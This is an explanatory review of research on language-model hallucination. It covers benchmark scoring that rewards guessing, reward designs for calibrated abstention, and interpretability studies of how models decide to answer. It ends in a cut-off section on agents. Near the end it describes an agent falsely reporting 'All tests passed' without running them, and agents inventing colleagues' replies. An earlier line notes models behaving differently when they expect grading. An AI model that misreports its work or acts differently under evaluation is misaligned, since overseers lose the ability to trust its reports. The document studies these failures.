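Ten tests are a small sample, and one of the four leaderboards stopped updating in 2025. But the tests were influential, and OpenAI and Google quoted scores from several of them when they released new models.

Results on SimpleQA, a set of 4,326 short questions about obscure facts, show the effect. Kalai and colleagues compare two small OpenAI models that answered without web search. The older one, o4-mini, scored slightly higher on accuracy, with 24% right against 22% for GPT-5-mini. But o4-mini abstained on only 1% of the questions and got 75% wrong, while GPT-5-mini abstained on 52% and got 26% wrong. When GPT-5-mini answered, it was right 46% of the time, compared with 24% for o4-mini.

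In a rerun for the *Nature* paper, o4-mini again beat GPT-5-mini on accuracy, by 20.6% to 16.0%. Kalai and colleagues then told both models that only right answers would earn credit and to make their best guess. GPT-5-mini almost stopped abstaining and took the lead, by 21.8% to 20.2%, which showed that it had scored lower because of caution rather than a lack of knowledge. Its wrong answers rose from 20.8% to 76.7%.

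### Stating the penalty in the question

Kalai and colleagues call a question "open rubric" if it includes the scoring rules for errors and abstentions. A model can then guess when errors carry no penalty and abstain when the penalty is high, as students do. They want developers to include these rules in the main tests, because extra tests for hallucination have little influence if the main tests still reward guessing.

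They tested which scoring rules would encourage a developer to adopt a simple method for reducing hallucination. In February 2026 they gave the SimpleQA questions to Gemini 3 Pro, GPT-5, Grok 4 and Claude Opus 4.5. Each model answered every question twice, then judged whether its two answers agreed. If they did, the system returned the first answer, and otherwise it abstained. A model that is guessing will often guess differently the second time, as DeepSeek-V3 did when asked for a birthday.

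The table shows the average score per question without and with this consistency check.

| Model | Ordinary accuracy | Open rubric, no penalty | Open rubric, penalty of 1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Pro | 0.71 → 0.61 | 0.71 → 0.73 | 0.46 → 0.55 |
| GPT-5 | 0.49 → 0.42 | 0.50 → 0.51 | 0.18 → 0.30 |
| Grok 4 | 0.49 → 0.36 | 0.49 → 0.51 | 0.22 → 0.26 |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 0.37 → 0.34 | 0.46 → 0.47 | 0.14 → 0.17 |

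The check lowered every model's ordinary accuracy because some of the answers it removed were right. For Gemini, it removed far more wrong answers than right ones. The published scores imply that Gemini's wrong answers fell from about 28% of the questions to about 9%, while its accuracy fell by ten points. A developer who looked only at accuracy would reject the method.

Under an open rubric, the check raised every score. Without a penalty for errors, abstaining has no benefit, so in that condition the model instead picked the better of its two answers. Gemini's 0.61 and 0.73 therefore come from different procedures, and the 0.73 shows only that asking twice can also help a model guess.

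With a penalty of 1 that the models weren't told about, the check also raised Gemini's score from 0.43 to 0.52 and GPT-5's from 0.05 to 0.28. Stating the penalty, which gives models the chance to adjust, raised GPT-5's score from 0.05 to 0.18 and Grok 4's from 0.02 to 0.22 even without the check.

The models nearly always abstained more when the stated penalty was higher, but not enough. With penalties of 3 and 9, all four scored below zero without the check, which is worse than if they had always answered "I don't know".

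### Limits and rival explanations

The experiment used one test, default settings and questions with a single short answer. Kalai and colleagues say it isn't a controlled comparison of the four models. They also accept that users rarely state a confidence threshold, so a test without a stated rule is closer to ordinary use. Such a test could also measure whether a model can judge how much an error matters, since inventing the meaning of an acronym usually does less harm than inventing the capacity limit of a lift. Scoring answers as right, wrong or abstained has no category for a reply such as "probably 1968, but check".

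A larger gap is that the experiment doesn't show how developers would respond to the scores, only what the scores would reward. OpenAI released GPT-5-mini even though it was less accurate on SimpleQA than o4-mini, so accuracy was not its only consideration. Three of the four authors work or have worked for OpenAI, which has an interest in explanations that place part of the cause outside its models.

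*The System Hallucination Scale (SHS)* (2026) gives scoring a smaller role, listing it as one of three complementary explanations for hallucination. The others are proofs that no model can be right about everything, and preference training, which rewards answers that agree with the user.

Web search doesn't remove the incentive to guess either. If a search finds nothing useful, a model graded only on right or wrong answers still scores better on average by guessing than by not answering. This may be one reason why the models in *HalluHard* kept making unsupported claims after searching.

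### Right-or-wrong rewards in reasoning models

Test scores influence a model indirectly, through the developer's choices, but in reinforcement learning the score can be the reward itself, so training can directly reinforce guessing. Reasoning models learn mathematics and programming largely from a reward of 1 for a right answer and 0 for anything else. Damani, Puri and colleagues (2025) write in *Beyond Binary Rewards* that almost all successful reinforcement learning for reasoning uses such rewards.

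Shi, Zhao and Song (2025), in *The Hallucination Tax of Reinforcement Finetuning*, trained four small open models on about 40,000 competition problems and told them to reply "I don't know" if they didn't know the answer. After training, the models declined to answer only 0% to 8% of a set of unanswerable word problems. Refusal rates had fallen by 80% or more in some cases.

One problem about a set of consecutive numbers was unanswerable because it omitted the first number. A model trained in the usual way assumed that the set had 18 numbers and answered 37.

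Shi and colleagues then replaced 10% of the training problems with unanswerable ones and rewarded the models for declining those. After this training, three of the models declined 79% to 85% of the unanswerable word problems, but the smallest, with 1.5 billion weights, declined only 4%. The training also led models to decline more factual questions that have no answer, such as where all aliens are located. Accuracy fell by at most five points on four sets of ordinary problems and by three to ten points on a fifth, which had only 40 problems.

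These results show that models can learn to recognise a faulty question, but not whether a model will decline to answer when the question is sound but its answer would be wrong, which is the usual situation with obscure facts.

*AbstentionBench* (2025) compared two open reasoning models with the ordinary chat models they were built from. Training for reasoning made the models more accurate but worse at abstaining. Giving one of the reasoning models more time to reason also raised its accuracy, but its abstention stayed the same or got worse. A system prompt describing when not to answer helped both kinds of model. *Answering the Unanswerable Is to Err Knowingly* (2025) reports that reasoning models often have internal signs that a problem can't be solved but fail to abstain.

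OpenAI's models followed a similar pattern for a time. In 2025, OpenAI measured more hallucination in reasoning models than in others, a result that Shi and colleagues cite. Both o4-mini and GPT-5-mini are reasoning models, but o4-mini had a 75% error rate on SimpleQA, while GPT-5-mini abstained on half of the same questions. Reasoning therefore doesn't force a model to guess, and the difference probably comes from how OpenAI trained the two.

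### Rewards for honest confidence

One remedy is to have the model state how confident it is and reward it for being accurate about that too. Damani and colleagues use this reward:

R = c − (q − c)²

Here c is 1 if the answer is right and 0 if it is wrong, and q is the confidence the model states, between 0 and 1. The squared term is the Brier score, which forecasters have long used. A right answer with 90% confidence earns 0.99. A wrong answer earns −0.81 with 90% confidence but only −0.01 with 10% confidence.

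If an answer has probability p of being right, the average reward is highest, at p², when the model states its confidence q as p. Since p² rises with p, the model also does best to choose the answer most likely to be right, and can't gain by giving a bad answer with low confidence.

Some measures of confidence lack this property. If the squared term is replaced by ln q for right answers and ln(1 − q) for wrong ones, an answer with a 50% chance of being right, given with 50% confidence, would earn about −0.19 on average. An answer that is certain to be wrong, given with 0% confidence, would earn 0, so the model would score higher by deliberately answering wrongly. *On the effectiveness of reward functions in reinforcement learning for confidence calibration* (2026) sets out general conditions for avoiding such loopholes.

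Damani and colleagues trained a Qwen model with seven billion weights on questions with supporting paragraphs, after removing some of the paragraphs. The average gap between the model's confidence and its accuracy was 0.37 after ordinary right-or-wrong training and 0.03 with their reward. Accuracy hardly changed, at 63.0% and 62.1%. In mathematics the gap fell from 0.26 to 0.10. On six kinds of question that weren't in the training data it fell from 0.46 to 0.21, so the model's confidence still didn't match its accuracy well on unfamiliar material.

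### Rewards for abstaining

A simpler reward gives 1 for a right answer, 0 for an abstention and −1 for a wrong answer, so answering raises the expected reward only when the model is more than 50% likely to be right. *TruthRL* (Wei, Yang and colleagues, 2025) compared this with a right-or-wrong reward on two small open models. Models trained with the right-or-wrong reward soon almost never abstained.

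The table shows results for Llama 3.1 with eight billion weights, averaged over four sets of questions for which the model had retrieved documents.

| Training | Right | Wrong |
|---|---|---|
| None, only a prompt | 37.7% | 54.1% |
| R-Tuning | 40.1% | 48.8% |
| Right-or-wrong reward | 52.2% | 47.7% |
| Reward of 1, 0 or −1 | 44.4% | 18.8% |

In the test with documents, the model avoided nearly four wrong answers for each right answer it lost, compared with the right-or-wrong reward. That ratio was about twice as high without documents, where wrong answers fell from 63.3% to 20.5% and right answers fell from 36.7% to 31.0%. R-Tuning, which uses examples to teach models to abstain, left far more wrong answers in the test with documents.

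A fixed penalty suits only one level of risk. Kalai and colleagues suggest that a single model could perform best at every threshold if the prompt states which threshold applies. But Mohamadi and colleagues argued in 2025 that one model lacks the capacity to serve every level of risk, so they trained a separate model for each penalty. Another team had tried training one model on many stated thresholds, but the model ignored them.

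*Reinforcement Learning Done Right for Explicit Confidence Targets* (He, He and colleagues, 2026) traces that failure to a detail of the training method, GRPO. GRPO has the model answer a question several times, subtracts the average reward from each reward and divides by the standard deviation, a measure of how spread out the rewards are. Suppose half the answers are right and half are wrong. With a penalty of 1 for wrong answers, the rewards are 1 and −1, and the adjustment leaves them unchanged. With a penalty of 9, the rewards are 1 and −9. Their average is −4 and their standard deviation is 5, so the adjusted rewards are again 1 and −1, and the model can't learn from the size of the penalty.

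With the division, a penalty's size affects training only when a group of answers includes right answers, wrong answers and abstentions. Such groups were rare, so He et al. dropped the division. Large penalties could then outweigh small ones, so the researchers gradually scaled down the rewards for high thresholds during training. Scaling all the rewards for one threshold equally doesn't change when answering has a higher expected reward than abstaining.

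As the threshold stated in the prompt rose from 10% to 90%, their four-billion-parameter model's abstention rate rose from about 19% to 49% across eight tests, and its accuracy on the questions it answered rose from about 68% to 81%. This is good evidence that one model can adjust to different levels of risk, although its accuracy still fell short of the requested 90%.

The results were much worse for obscure facts. On a checked version of SimpleQA, accuracy on the answered questions averaged 38 percentage points below the stated threshold, and a model with 30 billion parameters did hardly better. There was no shortfall on school mathematics. The training seems to help a model judge its reasoning more than its memory, which is the source of most factual errors.

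### How often leading models answer wrongly

*AA-Omniscience* (Jackson, Keating and colleagues, 2025) describes a factual test that penalises errors, run by the testing company Artificial Analysis. An AI agent wrote its 6,000 questions from authoritative sources, covering 42 topics in fields such as law, health and software engineering. Models have no search tool and are prompted to answer only if they are confident, because abstaining is better than being wrong. For a question on the energy content of coal coke to one decimal place, the right answer is 24.8, and "25" counts as partly correct.

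The test reports a net score, which is the percentage of right answers minus the percentage of wrong ones, and a hallucination rate:

hallucination rate = wrong / (wrong + partly correct + abstained)

The rate covers only the questions that the model didn't answer correctly, so it is higher than the share of all questions answered wrongly. In Artificial Analysis' *AA-Omniscience* results from April 2026, GPT-5.5 had an accuracy of 57% and a net score of 20. It therefore got 37% of all questions wrong, which is 86% of the 43% it didn't answer correctly.

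The table follows some of the leading models. Several of the figures for wrong answers and hallucination rates are approximate because they are calculated from the published accuracy and net score.

| Model and date of results | Right | Wrong | Hallucination rate | Net score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5, November 2025 | 39% | 49% | 81% | −10 |
| Claude 4.1 Opus, November 2025 | 36% | 31% | 49% | 5 |
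| GPT-5.5, April 2026 | 57% | 37% | 86% | 20 |
| Claude Fable 5.1, September 2026 | 67% | 24% | 73% | 43 |
| Claude Fable 5.2, December 2026 (new version of the test) | 79% | 12% | 57% | 67 |

GPT-5.5 had a higher hallucination rate than GPT-5 but gave fewer wrong answers, because it answered more questions correctly. When Artificial Analysis launched its benchmark in November 2025, only three of 36 models had a net score above zero. Artificial Analysis (2025) attributed Anthropic's lead to a low hallucination rate, while OpenAI and xAI owed their positions mainly to higher accuracy.

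The December results come from Artificial Analysis' *AA-Omniscience v1.1*, which dropped questions that had become too easy. Most models score lower on it, so the table probably understates the progress from Fable 5.1 to Fable 5.2, which Anthropic released in November. Models score almost the same on the published questions as on the secret ones, which suggests that they haven't simply memorised the answers.

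Google has been more cautious with Gemini 4. Two of its versions, Carbon and Argon, have hallucination rates of 4%, so they got at most about 4% of all questions wrong. Their net scores are below those of the leading Claude settings, so they must also have got fewer questions right than Fable 5.2, at most about two thirds.

Which model is better depends on how heavily errors are penalised. Fable 5.2 has the best net score, which uses a penalty of 1 per error. With a penalty of 9, its score would be about −29, worse than if it had answered no questions.

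A model can also have a low hallucination rate because it knows very little. In September, MiniCPM5-1B, a model with about a billion weights, had the lowest rate in Artificial Analysis' *AA-Omniscience* results, at 1%. Kalai and colleagues point out that a small model that knows no Māori can simply say so, while a model that knows some has to judge how confident to be in its answer. Jackson and colleagues acknowledge that a model that abstained on every question would have ranked fourth when the test launched.

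Artificial Analysis now penalises made-up content in some tests of longer work. It says that in its version of a legal test from the company Harvey, a document with a material hallucination earns no credit, even if it meets every other requirement.

### What developers report about their own models

Developers publish their own error rates in system cards, the technical reports that accompany new models. OpenAI's rates fell through 2025. *GPT‑5.2* (2025), an essay on that model's release, cites average hallucination rates of 16.8% for GPT-5 in its reasoning mode, 12.7% for GPT-5.1 and 10.9% for GPT-5.2. These rates aren't comparable with those from AA-Omniscience, which uses harder questions and a different definition of hallucination.

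Outsiders have found OpenAI's more recent reporting harder to interpret. Fortune (2026) reports that the September announcement of GPT-6 Astra gave the model's best score on each test, whichever reasoning setting produced it. Two Stanford researchers, Anka Reuel and Mike Hardy, told the magazine that OpenAI doesn't always explain properly in the system card how it ran its evaluations. Best scores are especially unhelpful for measuring hallucination, because the setting that produces the most right answers may not produce the fewest wrong ones.

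OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) also has a section on models that reason about how they will be graded. A model that expects right-or-wrong scoring might guess more often, or less often, during a test than in ordinary use, which is another reason to state the scoring rule.

Anthropic grades answers as correct, incorrect or uncertain and reports a net score. According to *Honesty & Hallucinations*, a guide to Claude Mythos Preview's system card, the model got 60.1% right on Anthropic's own set of 100 hard questions and was unsure about 12.9%, which leaves 27% wrong.

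Newer models haven't improved steadily. In July 2026 Anthropic reported a surprising number of cases in which Claude Opus 5 confidently stated an answer it was unsure of. In September Anthropic wrote that Claude Mythos 5.1 abstained less often than Mythos 5 on questions answered from memory. Mythos 5.1 gave more right answers, which would have raised its score on a test that counted only those, but it also gave more wrong ones, and its net score was slightly lower.

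## How a network decides to answer or abstain, 2024–2026

Kalai and colleagues explain why developers end up with models that guess, but not what happens inside the network. Experiments since 2022 suggest that models often have an internal sign that they lack an answer but respond anyway.

### Asking a model about its own answers

Kadavath, Conerly and colleagues (2022), in *Language Models (Mostly) Know What They Know*, had Anthropic models with up to 52 billion weights answer questions and then judge whether their answers were true. The probability a model assigned to "True" separated right answers from wrong ones fairly well. The separation improved when the model was first shown several of its other answers to the same question.

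The researchers also trained an extra output to predict, before the model answered, whether it would get a question right. After training on trivia alone, this output partly predicted which maths and programming questions the model could answer, although its probabilities on those questions were poorly calibrated. Its predicted probability of a correct answer also rose when the prompt included a relevant document, even though the training questions had come without documents, so the output responded to supplied facts as well as remembered ones.

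The extra output might only have learned which questions are hard for any model. To check this, Kadavath and colleagues compared two models of similar ability with different pretraining data. The models were only somewhat better at predicting their own results than each other's.

Asking a model whether it knows something is less reliable. In examples from *Fine-Tuning Language Models to Know What They Know* (2026), a model correctly named lignite as the brown, fibrous type of coal, but said it didn't know when the question began by asking whether it knew the answer. On another question, it said it didn't know when asked for the answer, but invented a detailed one when asked whether it knew.

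### Semantic entropy

Asked more than once for the target of the cancer drug sotorasib, a model may answer KRAS G12C, which is right, and later KRAS G12D. Such disagreement is a sign of guessing, but a model can also word the same answer in many ways. Farquhar, Kossen and colleagues (2024), in *Detecting hallucinations in large language models using semantic entropy*, solved this by sampling ten answers and having a second model group those that entail each other. They then computed the entropy, a measure of how spread out the answers are, over the groups:

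SE = −Σ P(c) ln P(c)

P(c) is the probability of group c. In the simpler version of the method, it is the share of sampled answers that fall into the group.

Suppose someone asks a model ten times when the pump manufacturer started business. Five answers give 1968 in various wordings, three give 1974 and two give 1986. The semantic entropy is −(0.5 ln 0.5 + 0.3 ln 0.3 + 0.2 ln 0.2), or about 1.03. It would be 0 if all ten answers gave 1968, and 2.30 if they gave ten different years. Without grouping the answers by meaning, ten differently worded sentences that all gave 1968 would also score 2.30.

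Farquhar and colleagues judged semantic entropy by its AUROC (area under the receiver operating characteristic curve), the chance that a randomly chosen right answer gets a higher confidence score than a randomly chosen wrong one. Guessing scores 0.5 and a perfect detector scores 1. Semantic entropy averaged 0.790 over 30 combinations of models and question sets. Entropy without grouping scored 0.691, and having the model judge its own answer, as Kadavath and colleagues did, scored 0.698.

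The grouping sometimes fails. When a model gave the launch date of a television service as "1998" in some answers and "1 October 1998" in others, the method treated this as disagreement. Entropy can also be high because a question has several right answers, as when a model is asked to name a novel by Virginia Woolf. *Uncertainty Quantification for Hallucination Detection in Large Language Models* distinguishes this kind of uncertainty, which more training data can't remove, from uncertainty due to missing knowledge.

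More seriously, semantic entropy can't detect an error that a model makes every time. If every page about the pump manufacturer wrongly gave 1986, the model would answer 1986 ten times and score 0, as it would for a correctly learned fact. Farquhar and colleagues accept this and think that consistent errors, such as common misconceptions, need a different method. Asking a model the same question twice takes less compute but also misses these errors.

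### Reading answerability from internal activity

A probe is a small classifier that takes the numbers in a network's internal state as input. Researchers train one on questions labelled as answerable or unanswerable, and it can then predict whether a new question is answerable before the model writes anything.

In *Knowing When Not to Answer*, Kamiński, Galyukshev and colleagues (2026) trained probes to distinguish answerable from unanswerable questions using the internal states of six open models with up to 31 billion weights. When the training and test questions came from the same dataset, the average AUROC was between 0.94 and 0.98, depending on the model, so the internal states differed clearly between the two kinds of question. The LessWrong post *abstention geometry knowledge and behaviour are dissociable* reports that Llama 3.1 8B's representation of whether a question has an answer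 is separate from its tendency to abstain.

*Detecting (Un)answerability in Large Language Models with Linear Directions* (2025) found a direction in the model's internal state that corresponds to unanswerable questions, and shifting the state in that direction made the model abstain.

Kamiński and colleagues made a model abstain whenever a probe predicted that a question was unanswerable. This worked better than leaving the model alone but worse than adding one line to the prompt telling it to abstain when unsure. Probes trained on single questions also did badly in conversations where a user described a task piece by piece. In 74% to 98% of these conversations, the probes indicated one or two turns too early that the model had enough information.

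### Familiar names

A successful probe shows that information is present but not how the network uses it. In *Do I Know This Entity?*, Ferrando, Obeso and colleagues (2024) studied this with sparse autoencoders, networks that break a model's internal state into a few active features, many of which people can interpret. They asked Gemma 2 models about basketball players, films, cities and songs. They counted a name as known if the model got at least two facts about it right, and as unknown if it got them all wrong.

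Some features were active almost only for known names and others almost only for unknown ones, whether the name belonged to a player, a film, a city or a song. One feature responded to "Michael Jordan" and "Yellow Submarine", and another to "Michael Joordan" and "Turquoise Submarine".

To test whether these features affected the answers, Ferrando and colleagues changed them while the model was running. Strengthening the unknown-name feature made the smallest Gemma chat model decline nearly all questions about unknown names, and even a question about a famous player. Strengthening the known-name feature made it invent details about Wilson Brown, a nonexistent player it had previously declined to discuss. The effects were weaker in the larger Gemma model and in Llama 3.1 8B.

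These features, which Ferrando and colleagues had found in the pretrained model, also controlled refusals in the chat version, so post-training seems to have used a distinction that pretraining had already produced. The unknown-name feature also made the later attention heads that normally fetch facts about a name attend less to the name.

In 2025, researchers at Anthropic traced a similar mechanism in Claude 3.5 Haiku, a commercial model. They found "can't answer" features that are active by default in conversations with a user. Features for familiar names and known answers suppress them. When asked which sport Michael Jordan plays, the model answers basketball. When asked about Michael Batkin, an unfamiliar name, it declines because nothing suppresses the "can't answer" features. When the researchers activated the known-answer features, the model named a seemingly random sport for Batkin.

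This mechanism can fail when a name is familiar but the model lacks the requested fact. When asked for a paper by the AI researcher Andrej Karpathy, Claude named a famous image-recognition paper that he didn't write. The familiar-name features were weakly active, and when the researchers suppressed them strongly enough, the model declined to answer. This may be one reason invented references often name real researchers.

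The Anthropic team identified only part of the mechanism. The changes they made had to be much larger than the features' normal activity, and activating the unfamiliar-name features didn't make the model decline the question about Jordan.

### The commit-abstain circuit

Nguyen, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *The Commit-Abstain Circuit*, measured how strongly a model favours answering just before it writes its first token. They listed 17 tokens that usually begin an abstention, such as "Unfortunately" and "Unclear", and treated all other tokens as the start of an answer. The margin is:

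Δ = z(c*) − z(a*)

Here z is a token's score before the network converts scores into probabilities, c* is the highest-scoring answering token and a* is the highest-scoring abstaining token. If "Yes" scores 14 and "Unfortunately" scores 11, the margin is 3 and the model favours answering. A negative margin favours abstaining. The sign of the margin matched what the model then did in 97.6% of cases. In most of the others, the model started an answer and then abstained.

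The researchers tested ten models with 3 to 14 billion weights on 1,000 questions from each of three datasets. Half of the questions were unanswerable. KUQ's unanswerable questions concern matters with no known answer, such as unsolved problems or future events. In SQuAD 2.0, the unanswerable questions come with a passage that doesn't contain the answer. MuSiQue's questions require facts from several documents, and the unanswerable ones are missing one of those documents. The table averages the published results for the ten models. AUROC here is the chance that a random answerable question has a higher margin than a random unanswerable one.

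| Dataset | AUROC | Unanswerable, but margin favoured answering | Answerable, but margin favoured abstaining |
|---|---|---|---|
| KUQ | 0.79 | 33% | 24% |
| SQuAD 2.0 | 0.79 | 39% | 22% |
| MuSiQue | 0.86 | 10% | 42% |
| Average | 0.81 | 27% | 29% |

The margin distinguished answerable from unanswerable questions with a mean AUROC of 0.811, but it still favoured answering on 27% of the unanswerable ones, ranging from 11% for the best model to 41% for the worst. The models abstained on answerable questions about as often. They answered too readily on SQuAD 2.0 and abstained too readily on MuSiQue, so no single adjustment to the margin would fix both problems.

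Nguyen and colleagues then looked for the parts of each network that produce the margin. A network's final state is the sum of the outputs of its attention heads and feed-forward layers, so the margin can be split into one contribution from each, plus a remainder. They attached an adjustable gate to roughly 80 promising components in each model and trained the gates to raise the margin on answerable questions and lower it on unanswerable ones. They then pushed all the gates toward open, and separately toward closed, and recorded which ones stayed closed in the first case and open in the second.

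A median of 5.2% of a model's components passed this test, and Nguyen and colleagues call them the commit-abstain circuit. The contributions of these components alone gave the margin the right sign in 88.4% of cases. On unanswerable questions, contributions in favour of answering built up over the first 80% of the layers, whether or not the model eventually abstained. The margin then fell sharply when the model abstained, but when it answered, the margin rose for longer and the late correction was too weak. Nguyen and colleagues therefore describe hallucination on such questions as a failure of control rather than of knowledge.

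The researchers tested this by amplifying the components' output. Tripling the output of the components they had labelled abstention-promoting reduced unsupported answers from 29.6% to 19.7%, but raised needless abstentions from 32.0% to 41.5%. Even a thousandfold increase didn't eliminate unsupported answers, whereas the same increase in the answer-promoting components almost eliminated needless abstentions.

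The labels are imprecise, though. When the researchers removed the components labelled abstention-promoting, four of the ten models abstained more often. The gates sort components by whether they add more to the margin on answerable or on unanswerable questions, which isn't the same as whether they push towards answering or abstaining.

Nguyen and colleagues trained a small classifier on the circuit's contributions and let it decide whether the model should answer. On questions it hadn't seen, it made the right decision 81.4% of the time, compared with 69.2% for the margin alone. A classifier that used the same number of other components, chosen at random, gained almost nothing. The circuit-based classifier reduced needless abstentions from 32.0% to 12.7%. Unsupported answers, estimated from the published figures, fell only from about 30% to about 25%, so most of the gain came from answering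 more of the questions that had answers.

Some of the dataset labels are also debatable. According to one SQuAD passage, many of Labour's key figures did not return to the Scottish Parliament, but the question is whose key figures did return. A Ministral model replied that Labour's did not. This reply counts as an unsupported answer in the test, although it agrees with the passage and corrects the question.

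### A shared cause of factual and contextual errors

Each model's circuit covers all three datasets, so the same components influence the decision to answer or abstain both when a fact is unknown and when it is missing from a passage. This suggests that factual and contextual errors share a last step, in which the network fails to abstain. This interpretation fits the earlier finding that a relevant document raises a model's predicted chance of answering correctly.

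The networks could share a last step and still detect the two kinds of missing fact in different ways. Kamiński and colleagues tested this by training a probe on one kind of unanswerable question and applying it to another. Probes transferred well between two sets of maths problems with missing information (AUROC 0.77 to 0.97), and between SQuAD 2.0 and MuSiQue (0.77 to 0.90). But a probe trained on questions with no known answer scored close to chance on one of the maths sets (0.46 to 0.57).

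This result depended on the choice of layer and on wording, so it may not be evidence for separate signals. In KUQ and a similar dataset, SelfAware, the answerable questions come from ordinary quiz collections and the unanswerable ones were written separately. A simple classifier that uses only the words in a question separates the two kinds with an AUROC of 0.94 on both datasets. When Kamiński and colleagues removed the part of the internal state that wording could predict, the gap between the two kinds of question narrowed or disappeared in several models. They consider the matter unresolved.

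The commit-abstain results probably have the same problem. The added classifier improved decisions by about 22 points on KUQ, but only 8 on SQuAD 2.0 and 7 on MuSiQue, where answerable and unanswerable questions are harder to tell apart by their wording. Some of the gain on KUQ may come from recognising a style of question.

KUQ is also an imperfect stand-in for factual errors, because its unanswerable questions have no known answers, unlike the question of when the pump manufacturer started business. Nguyen and colleagues didn't study wrong answers to questions that have answers. Their circuit therefore can't explain why a model answers 24 months when the warranty in its prompt is for 18, an error that depends more on the components that carry supplied and remembered facts. The evidence so far supports a shared failure to abstain when information is missing, but not a shared cause of all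 factual and contextual errors.

### Errors without an internal warning

Models sometimes give wrong answers with no sign of doubt, even when they can give the right ones. In *Trust Me, I'm Wrong*, Simhi, Itzhak and colleagues (2025) selected questions that a model consistently answered correctly, then asked them again with an unusual introduction. In one version, a child asks for help with a school project, and in another, a student named Bob is taking a test in which guessing is better than leaving a blank.

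Between 10% and 40% of the resulting errors were above the threshold that best separated confident from unconfident answers. *HACK* (2025), a follow-up, found 9% to 43%. The same questions tended to cause these errors under both introductions, so the errors weren't just noise. For a Llama model answering trivia questions, the two sets of confident errors overlapped by 27%, compared with about 4% for random sets of errors of the same size. Fine-tuning made errors more confident. About a fifth of a pretrained Mistral model's errors had a probability of at least 50%, while about a fifth of the fine-tuned version's errors had a probability of at least 90%.

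Simhi and colleagues measured confidence from the model's output, so a probe of its internal states might still have detected the errors. Cheang, Chan and colleagues (*Do LLMs Really Know What They Don't Know?*, 2025) found that whether a probe can do this depends on the type of error. If a model knows nothing about Brenda Johnston, it may give a random city as her birthplace. If it completes "Barack Obama was born in the city of" with "Chicago", it is using a real association, since Obama's name often appears near Chicago in training text. The same association gives the right answer when the question is where Obama studied.

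Cheang and colleagues sorted errors in Llama 3 8B and a Mistral model into two kinds by blocking the attention from the person's name to the rest of the prompt. If this changed the model's predictions more than it did for the average correct answer, they classed the error as associated. In Llama, error detectors scored an AUROC of 0.86 to 0.93 on the other errors but 0.48 to 0.69 on associated ones. Training the model to refuse worked on 82% of the other errors and 33% of the associated ones.

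Part of this result follows from the definition, since an error counts as associated only if the model relies on the name as heavily as it does for correct answers. But associated errors and correct answers also looked alike on measures not used to sort them, such as the strength of the name's internal representation. Cheang and colleagues conclude that a network's internal state mainly reflects whether it is recalling something, not whether the recalled information is true.

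Associated errors made up about 16% of all errors in Llama and, by the published figures, about 29% of its errors on well-known subjects. Well-known subjects probably make up more of people's questions than of researchers' datasets, so these errors, which come without a warning, may be a larger share of the errors users see.

### Whether the findings apply to leading models

Most of this evidence comes from models far smaller than the leading ones, because outsiders can't inspect the internal activity of commercial systems. Nguyen and colleagues repeated their method on two models with 27 and 35 billion weights, where the added classifier improved decisions by 6.3 points on average. Larger models in the same family also tended to have a more informative margin. But Simhi and colleagues found that confident errors persisted in larger models, and were at least as confident in a Gemma model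 with 27 billion weights as in one with 9 billion.

Leading models also usually reason before they reply, so their first token starts the reasoning and doesn't determine whether they will answer. Researchers would have to measure the margin later or track how it changes. A model may also detect while reasoning that it lacks a fact, which the experiments on first tokens can't capture.

The behaviour of commercial models gives some indirect evidence. GPT-5-mini, for example, almost stopped abstaining on SimpleQA when told to guess. If its earlier answers stayed the same, the published scores imply that it got only about 9% of the newly attempted questions right, compared with 43% of those it had already answered. It must therefore have had some usable signal of which answers it lacked, but only researchers with access to its weights could check whether that signal comes from a circuit like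 the one in the small models.

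## Agents and the dispute over what counts as hallucination, 2023–2026

An agent is a language model that works on a task in a loop. It chooses an action, such as clicking a button or running a command, reads the result and chooses again, often for dozens of steps. A chatbot's false answer usually does harm only if somebody acts on it, but an agent can act on its own errors before anyone reads them.

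An agent can also make all three kinds of error at once. Suppose the pump manufacturer tells an agent to repair its online shop, run the tests and report back. The agent changes the code and reports "All tests passed", but it never ran them. The report is a factual error because it is false, and a contextual error because the command log in the agent's prompt contains no test run. Skipping the tests is an instruction-following error. Anyone counting hallucinations has to decide whether this is one, several or something else.

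### Missing buttons and invented replies

*MIRAGE-Bench* (Zhang, Sun and colleagues, 2025) sorts agents' hallucinations by what they conflict with: the task instructions, the history of earlier actions, or the current observation, such as a web page. In one case, an agent had to message several colleagues about their passwords. After writing to Mike Chen, it tried to open the chat with Mark Johnson but got the command wrong, so the page didn't change. The agent assumed the command had worked and sent Mark's password to Mike.

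Another agent needed a colleague's approval to delete some code. The colleague asked a question that nothing in the task could answer, and the agent made up the answer "1-2 weeks". Other agents clicked buttons that weren't on the page, or invented a reply from someone who hadn't answered and carried on. Inventing a reply is much like inventing a tool's result, because in both cases the agent writes text that should have come from outside. Zhang and colleagues suspect that training on chat encourages this, since a chatbot is expected to fill gaps.

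An agent rarely takes the same path twice, which makes such errors hard to reproduce. The researchers therefore ran agents in six test environments and saved the whole prompt at moments when it contained enough information for a correct decision. An AI model, o4-mini, wrote variations on some of these prompts. Each tested model then chose one next action, and o4-mini judged that action as faithful, incomplete or hallucinated.

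Among the models that completed the test, hallucination rates ranged from 29.0% for Claude 3.7 Sonnet to 44.2% for Llama 3.1 70B, with GPT-4o at 33.9%. When the goal was impossible, such as filling in a field that the form didn't have, the rates were 41% to 65%. All these models are now old, and the researchers chose moments when agents were likely to go wrong. The judge agreed with human labels on only about 76% of a sample, so small differences between models mean little.

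### How one false belief spreads

Researchers say an agent has a false belief when its text or actions imply something untrue about its situation. Whatever the agent writes becomes part of the prompt for its next step. If it wrongly writes "I have opened the chat with Mark", it is likely to write a message meant for Mark next. Even rare errors matter in long tasks. If an agent has a 1% chance of forming a false belief at each step, and the errors are independent, it will form at least one false belief in about 63% of 100-step tasks.

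Unlike a chatbot answering from memory, an agent gets feedback that can correct its errors, but models often fail to use this feedback. In one part of *MIRAGE-Bench*, the history included an action that the environment had clearly marked as a mistake, and the models that completed the test still hallucinated in 19% to 40% of cases. Each test stops after one action, so it can't show how much an error would affect later actions.

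*HalluWorld* (Liu, Gangal and colleagues, 2026) tests whether models can keep track of a changing situation. It has 839 questions about grid-based games, 350 about chess positions and 529 about records of software work at a Linux command line. A program computes the right answers for the games and chess. GPT-5.4 wrote the command-line questions and answers from the records and from changes to the files. Some of these questions are about whether a command succeeded, so a wrong answer can mean reporting a failure as a success.

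The table shows four of the models and the percentage of questions each got wrong. The last column covers the command-line questions that test whether a model recognises when it lacks enough information.

| Model | Grid games | Chess | Command line | Command line, recognising missing information |
|---|---|---|---|---|
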